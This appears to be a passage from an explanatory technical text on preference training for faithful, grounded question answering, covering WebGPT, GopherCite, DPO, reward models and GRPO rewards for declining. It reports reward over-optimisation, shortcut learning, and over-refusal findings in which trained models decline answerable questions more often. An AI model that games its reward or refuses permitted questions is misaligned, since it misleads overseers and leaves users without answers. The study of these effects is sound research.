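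Best-of-64 sampling gave a larger gain than reinforcement learning, and raters preferred its answers to the imitation model's 68% of the time. Raters also preferred the best-of-64 answers to the demonstrators' own answers 56% of the time, and to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. A model that only imitates people would not normally beat them, although it could by making fewer careless mistakes.

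A 68% win rate corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.75. Doubling the number of demonstrations raised the reward by only about 0.13, so if the trend continued, matching best-of-64 would take nearly six doublings, or over 300,000 demonstrations. Jin and colleagues found that reward models with higher scores on RAG-RewardBench gave better results in best-of-n sampling on retrieval tasks.

Combining reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling worked little better than best-of-n sampling alone. Nakano and colleagues suggest that this is because both methods optimise against the same reward model, and because reinforcement learning makes a model's answers more alike, which leaves best-of-n sampling less variety to choose from. A second reward model, trained on separate comparisons, predicted human preferences well except after reinforcement learning. That exception is a typical sign of over-optimisation,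 in which the reward keeps rising after the answers have stopped improving.

Reinforcement learning can go further wrong than best-of-64, probably because it can change the likelihood of an answer much more. Best-of-64 can make an answer at most 64 times as likely as before. In reinforcement learning, the optimal solution multiplies the odds between two answers by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, where $\Delta r$ is their reward gap. With a gap of 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the odds change by a factor of about 22,000. Reinforcement learning can therefore make a rare kind of answer common if the reward model overrates it.

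Menick and colleagues began training GopherCite without demonstrations. They showed the base model a few examples, had it write tens of thousands of answers with quotes, and asked people to pick out the good ones, which produced about 5,000 training examples. They fine-tuned the model for just 60 steps on answers that were both plausible and supported, then trained a reward model and used it for reinforcement learning. GopherCite also wrote several answers from different search results and showed the one with the highest reward.

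Raters judged answers to be both plausible and supported 80% of the time on a filtered set of short factual questions and 67% of the time on ELI5 questions. The system could decline to answer when the highest reward was too low. When it declined the third of questions with the lowest rewards, these rates rose to 90% on the remaining factual questions and 80% on the remaining ELI5 questions.

Those percentages leave out what happened to the declined questions. For every 100 questions, the approximate results are:

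| Outcome | Factual, all answered | Factual, a third declined | ELI5, all answered | ELI5, a third declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 80 | 60 | 67 | 53 |
| Bad answer | 20 | 7 | 33 | 13 |
| Declined | 0 | 33 | 0 | 33 |

On the factual questions, declining avoided 13 bad answers but lost 20 good ones, so it was worthwhile only if a bad answer does at least 1.5 times as much harm as a good answer does good. On ELI5, declining avoided about 20 bad answers and lost 14 good ones, so the threshold was about 0.7.

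The reward can also be low when the documents contain the answer, for example if the search found the right page but the model picked a poor quote. Developers can choose how often such a system declines to answer, but it may decline for reasons unrelated to the text.

### Separate rewards for each criterion

An overall reward gives answer A in the railway example a single score, which covers both the correct deadline and the invented payment date. Wu and colleagues instead used separate reward models for relevance, factual support and completeness, and some of these models score individual sentences. A sentence-level reward can penalise the sentence containing the invented date without penalising the deadline.

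The simplest way to combine such rewards is a weighted sum:

$$R(y) = w_{\text{rel}}\, r_{\text{rel}}(y) + w_{\text{sup}}\, r_{\text{sup}}(y) + w_{\text{com}}\, r_{\text{com}}(y).$$

To see how the weights work, suppose each irrelevant sentence, unsupported sentence or missing point lowers the score on its criterion by one. Answer A loses a point for support and answer B loses one for completeness. A new answer, D, gives the procedure and the deadline but adds "Bicycles need a separate ticket", so it loses a point for relevance.

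| Relevance weight | Support weight | Completeness weight | A | B | D | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | -1 | -0.5 | -1 | B |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | -0.5 | -1 | -1 | A |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | -1 | -1 | -0.5 | D |

The answer whose fault has the lowest weight always wins. Answer C makes a false claim about the passage and omits both the procedure and the deadline, so it loses to A and B under any positive weights.

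An answer with only the procedure and the deadline scores 0 and beats all four. If the model can write that answer, the exact weights matter much less. They matter most when it can't avoid every fault, for example when a long document makes it hard to be complete without making a mistake.

The quality of each reward model matters as much as its weight. If the support model detects only half of the invented sentences, the average penalty for inventing one is half as large. With a weight of 1 for support and 0.5 for completeness, A and B then have the same expected reward, although the developer meant support to count twice as much as completeness.

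### Pairs with a known fault

A developer can also make one answer worse on purpose, so that the reason for the preference is known. In *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*, Rosset, Zheng and colleagues (2023) built pairs around five principles, using answers from forums and ChatGPT. They asked people and GPT-4 which answer in each pair was better. The table shows how often each chose the answer intended to be better.

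| Principle | Intended winner | Intended loser | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | Top-voted forum answer | Worst forum answer | 79.1% | 94.0% |
| Relevance | ChatGPT's answer | Answer to a related question | 85.5% | 93.5% |
| Grounding | ChatGPT with web passages | ChatGPT without them | 57.4% | 71.2% |
| Grounding | ChatGPT with relevant passages | ChatGPT with irrelevant ones | 89.0% | 91.6% |
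| Truthfulness | ChatGPT with web passages | The same answer with false claims | 74.5% | 93.2% |
| Thoroughness | Two top forum answers combined | Top-voted forum answer | 80.3% | 77.5% |

For truthfulness, a model split a good answer into claims, made each claim false but believable, and recombined them. This gives a reliable label without asking a person to find the error.

Access to web passages was a much weaker basis for a label. Rosset and colleagues found that ChatGPT could often answer well without them. They say they removed any type of pair on which people chose the intended winner less than 70% of the time, but they also report results for models trained on pairs labelled by access to passages, so it is unclear which pairs they kept.

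They trained reward models with a margin loss,

$$\mathcal{L} = \max\big(0,\ \lambda - [r(y_w) - r(y_l)]\big),$$

which becomes zero once the better answer leads by $\lambda$. For forum answers, $\lambda$ was the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of votes, so an answer with 100 votes had to lead one with 10 votes by 1. For pairs involving model-written answers, it was usually 0.25. They didn't train a model to write answers, so their results concern only the reward.

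Adding documents to a reward model's input doesn't ensure that it uses them well. A 220-million-parameter model was trained on every type of pair except the irrelevant-passage and thoroughness pairs. When it couldn't read the web passages, it preferred ChatGPT's answer written with them to the one written without them 71% of the time. When it could read them, this fell to 23%. After the researchers added training pairs contrasting relevant and irrelevant passages, the figure with passages rose to 74%.

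Those pairs apparently helped the small model connect an answer with its evidence. In a 7-billion-parameter version trained on all the pairs, the passages made little difference (74% without them, 72% with them).

The reward models also learned some constructed differences too well. The 7-billion-parameter version scored the combined forum answer above the top-voted one 99% of the time, although people preferred it only 80% of the time. It may have learned to recognise ChatGPT's way of combining answers rather than thoroughness. When GPT-4's scores set the margins, the model's figure fell to 59%, well below people's.

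The larger model predicted the human choice in 60% of WebGPT's comparisons, which were not in the training data, or 61% with GPT-4's margins. Always choosing the longer answer gets 57%. Learning what makes an answer win in the constructed pairs therefore wasn't enough to predict the preferences of WebGPT's raters reliably.

**What DPO learns from one pair.** Take the full railway passage and the question about refunds.

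- **Preferred:** "Send a claim through the account that bought the ticket, no later than one hour before departure."
- **Rejected:** "Send a claim through the account that bought the ticket, no later than one day before departure."

DPO compares how far training has changed the log-probabilities of the two answers. A language model writes from left to right, so the words before "hour" and "day" contribute equally to both answers and cancel. The identical words after them probably contribute little. The pair therefore mainly teaches the model to write "hour" rather than "day" after this passage and question.

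If the model starts with odds of 2 to 1 in favour of "hour" and training raises them to 8 to 1, the difference in log-probability grows by $\log 4 \approx 1.39$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss falls from 0.693 to only 0.626, so training continues to widen the difference. Because the loss depends only on this difference, it can fall even if both answers become less likely, as long as the probability of the rejected answer falls by a larger factor.

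This pair doesn't require the model to read the passage, because the model could learn to prefer "one hour" in any answer about refunds. A second pair can prevent this by changing the deadline in the passage to one day, keeping the same two answers and swapping the labels. A model that ignores the passage has to treat both cases the same way, so its average loss across the two pairs can't go below 0.693.

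Datasets with contradictory texts provide material for such pairs. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* took its altered texts from ConFiQA, the dataset from *Context-DPO* (Bi, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It also lists Context-DPO among the methods that use preference optimisation to improve faithfulness.

The type of fault in the rejected answers also affects what a model learns about length. If the rejected answer is always the preferred one plus an invented sentence, the shared beginning cancels out and the pair teaches the model to stop earlier. A model can learn this without learning whether the document supports its claims. Pairs in which the rejected answer omits a needed fact, such as the deadline, encourage longer answers.

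### A model's own judgments

The PROFILE study found a large gap between how models judge summaries and how they write them. Oh and colleagues tried to close this gap by training a model on its own judgments. They tested this only on summaries of Reddit posts.

The researchers used the version of Tülu 2.5 trained with a 70B reward model. It wrote five summaries of each post, one for each target score from 1 to 5, then judged them in pairs. The researchers reordered the summaries by number of wins, so the one with the most wins became the example for a score of 5. They fine-tuned the model on 4,000 such examples and tested it on 500 new ones.

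| Training | Factor-level alignment | Pairs of factors in the human order |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.111 | 25 of 45 |
| The model's own judgments | 0.156 | 26 of 45 |
| Responses people preferred | -0.111 | 20 of 45 |

Oh and colleagues call the improvement from self-judgment significant, but it is only one more pair of factors in the same order as in the human ranking, which could easily happen by chance. The drop after training on human-preferred responses is larger, at five pairs, but a few small changes in the factor scores could also explain it. None of these figures measures whether people liked the new summaries better.

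The model was also a poor judge of individual summaries. Its choices matched people's on only 52% of pairs, although its factor-level alignment as a judge was 0.644. Its choices may therefore have reflected roughly the right priorities overall, but many of the labels were probably wrong.

A second experiment used feedback without changing the model's weights. A model wrote two summaries of a post, GPT-4o chose the better one and explained why, and the original model used the explanation to write an improved version. The researchers then compared the changes in each factor with people's priorities. For the three models tested, alignment with those priorities ranged from 0.16 to 0.45 with feedback, but from -0.42 to -0.07 when the models revised their summaries without it.

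This effect, from 100 samples, is larger and suggests that models don't apply their judging criteria when simply asked to improve a text. But GPT-4o wrote the explanations, so for two of the three models the gain reflects another model's judgment, which may be better than their own.

There may also be less to gain in document-based question answering, where GPT-4o's ordering of the factors was already similar when writing and judging.

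### When raters miss the error

An overall reward depends on raters noticing errors. Nakano and colleagues report that WebGPT's factual mistakes usually came from paraphrasing or combining information rather than from wild inventions. A rater has to compare a sentence closely with its reference to catch such a mistake. Citations also made the answers look more authoritative, which could lead users to rely too much on the answers.

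Rosset and colleagues knew which answers in their study contained false claims, so their results can be used to estimate how often raters miss errors. People chose the corrupted answer over the original in about a quarter of pairs. They couldn't call a tie, so we would expect this result if they noticed the false claims in about half of the pairs and guessed in the rest. GPT-4 chose the corrupted answer only 7% of the time.

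Comparisons with the top-voted forum answer give similar results. People preferred ChatGPT's answer with web passages to the forum answer 63% of the time, and the corrupted version 39% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry model, the false claims therefore lowered the reward by about 1.0 points, close to the 1.1 points implied by the direct comparison. For GPT-4, the two estimates are 2.3 and 2.6. False claims lowered an answer's reward much less when people judged it than when GPT-4 did, and a sufficiently attractive answer could make up for them.

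Training can greatly amplify such mistakes. In the railway example, raters might choose between answer A and a version that stops after the deadline. Suppose those who notice the invented payment date pick the shorter version, and those who miss it prefer the extra detail. If 40% notice, A wins 60% of the time, and an accurate reward model scores it 0.41 higher.

With $\beta = 0.1$, the best solution to the reinforcement-learning objective multiplies the odds in A's favour by about 58. If the starting model added the invented sentence in 10% of its answers, the trained model would add it in over 86%. Best-of-64 sampling is no safer, because there would be a 99.9% chance that at least one of the 64 answers contained the sentence, and the reward model would pick such an answer.

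If 60% of raters notice instead, the same calculation reduces the rate of invention from 10% to about 0.2%. Training therefore lowers or raises the rate depending on whether raters catch slightly more or slightly less than half of the errors. Real training wouldn't reach either extreme so neatly, because the answers would also differ in other ways and developers usually stop earlier.

If raters consistently miss a certain kind of error, collecting more comparisons won't solve the problem, because the reward model learns from their choices and won't penalise it either. Nakano and colleagues found that doubling the number of comparisons made the reward model about 1.8 percentage points more accurate at predicting raters' choices. They suggest training models to find evidence both for and against a claim, so that raters don't rely only on references chosen to support one side.

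### Rewards from automatic checks

If researchers know whether a text contains the answer, they can reward a model for answering or declining without asking a rater. *Rethinking Faithfulness* tested this in 2026 with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that samples several responses to one prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The rewards were:

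| Text | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Declining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | +1 | 0 | -1 |
| Insufficient | -1 | -1 | +1 |

An answer from memory therefore gets -1 even if it is true. This checks whether the text contains enough information, not whether it supports each sentence of the answer.

The rewards also determine how sure a model should be before it answers. Let $p$ be the probability that the text is sufficient, and $q$ the probability that the model answers correctly if it is. Answering has an expected reward of $pq - (1-p)$, and declining has $1 - 2p$. Answering is better when

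$$p > \frac{2}{3+q}.$$

A model that is always right on sufficient texts should answer when $p$ is above 50%, and one that is right half the time should answer when $p$ is above 57%. These rewards remove the incentive to guess on insufficient texts, but on sufficient ones a wrong answer still gets a higher reward than declining, even though a user might well prefer the model to decline.

The training set had about 4,000 questions, half of which needed several passages. The table shows the results for multi-passage questions in the test set, before and after training.

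| Model | Answered without enough information | Declined despite enough information | Correct when the text was sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.6% → 18.1% | 6.5% → 10.6% | 73.8% → 76.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 37.4% → 20.0% | 23.9% → 12.5% | 45.9% → 69.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 32.9% → 15.8% | 25.8% → 16.0% | 56.8% → 74.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 57.0% → 22.8% | 17.9% → 17.8% | 38.2% → 58.5% |

These are large gains, but the training and test texts came from the same process. In the multi-passage questions, a model could learn to look for the irrelevant passage that had replaced a needed one. An ordinary search result that is on topic but lacks the answer wouldn't give that clue.

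**Shortcuts.** A second experiment confirmed that models can learn the wrong cue. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on sufficient texts from multi-passage questions and insufficient texts from single-passage questions. The model then declined 62% of single-passage questions even when the text was sufficient, and answered 63% of multi-passage questions even when the text was insufficient. When the researchers reversed the two sources, the model declined 96% of answerable multi-passage questions. It had apparently learned to decline by question type. Training on both the sufficient and insufficient versions of each question removed most of this problem, for the same reason that swapping the deadline helps in the DPO example.

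### Does faithfulness make models less willing to answer?

The balance of sufficient and insufficient texts in the training data strongly affects how willing a model is to answer. In *Rethinking Faithfulness*, models trained only on insufficient texts declined so often that none got both versions of a question right. When trained only on sufficient texts, both Llama models answered every question they should have declined. An even mix gave the best or nearly the best results for all three models tested.

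Even with balanced pairs, some models became too cautious. The main experiment tested four models on four sets of questions. Answering without enough information became less common in 15 of the 16 combinations, but refusing to answer despite having enough became more common in nine. For Qwen3-1.7B on single-passage questions, the rate of these unnecessary refusals rose from 11% to 24%.

Accuracy on sufficient texts still improved in 15 of the 16 cases. A trained model can therefore decline more answerable questions and yet answer more of them correctly, because it gives fewer wrong answers. The paper reports that general abilities stayed comparable, although Qwen3-4B's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 34.9% to 31.0%.

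WebGPT is an older example of truthfulness and willingness to answer rising together. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the largest GPT-3 model responded "I have no comment" to 49% of questions when given a prompt that encouraged helpful answers. WebGPT almost always tried to answer, and was still truthful more often. About 75% of its answers were true, and 54% were both true and informative. However, it sometimes relied on bad sources, and gave one answer stating that the power of thought can make a wish come true. Its search engine and training differed from GPT-3's setup in several ways, so preference training can't explain all of the improvement.

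The effect on completeness is less clear. In Rosset and colleagues' study, adding thoroughness pairs to the small reward model's training didn't weaken its preference for grounded answers when it could read the passages. Its accuracy in comparing answers with and without web passages rose from 74% to 79%, and its accuracy in comparing answers with relevant and irrelevant passages stayed at 98%. This suggests that one reward model can learn both criteria, but it doesn't show that a model trained with it would write answers that satisfy both.

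The rewards in *Rethinking Faithfulness* don't measure completeness. For example, the partial reply to the shortened railway passage, which gives only the deadline, earns +1 if the automatic check counts it as declining to answer, the same as a bare "I don't know". If the check counts it as an answer, the reply earns -1. Including the deadline can therefore lower the model's reward but can't raise it.
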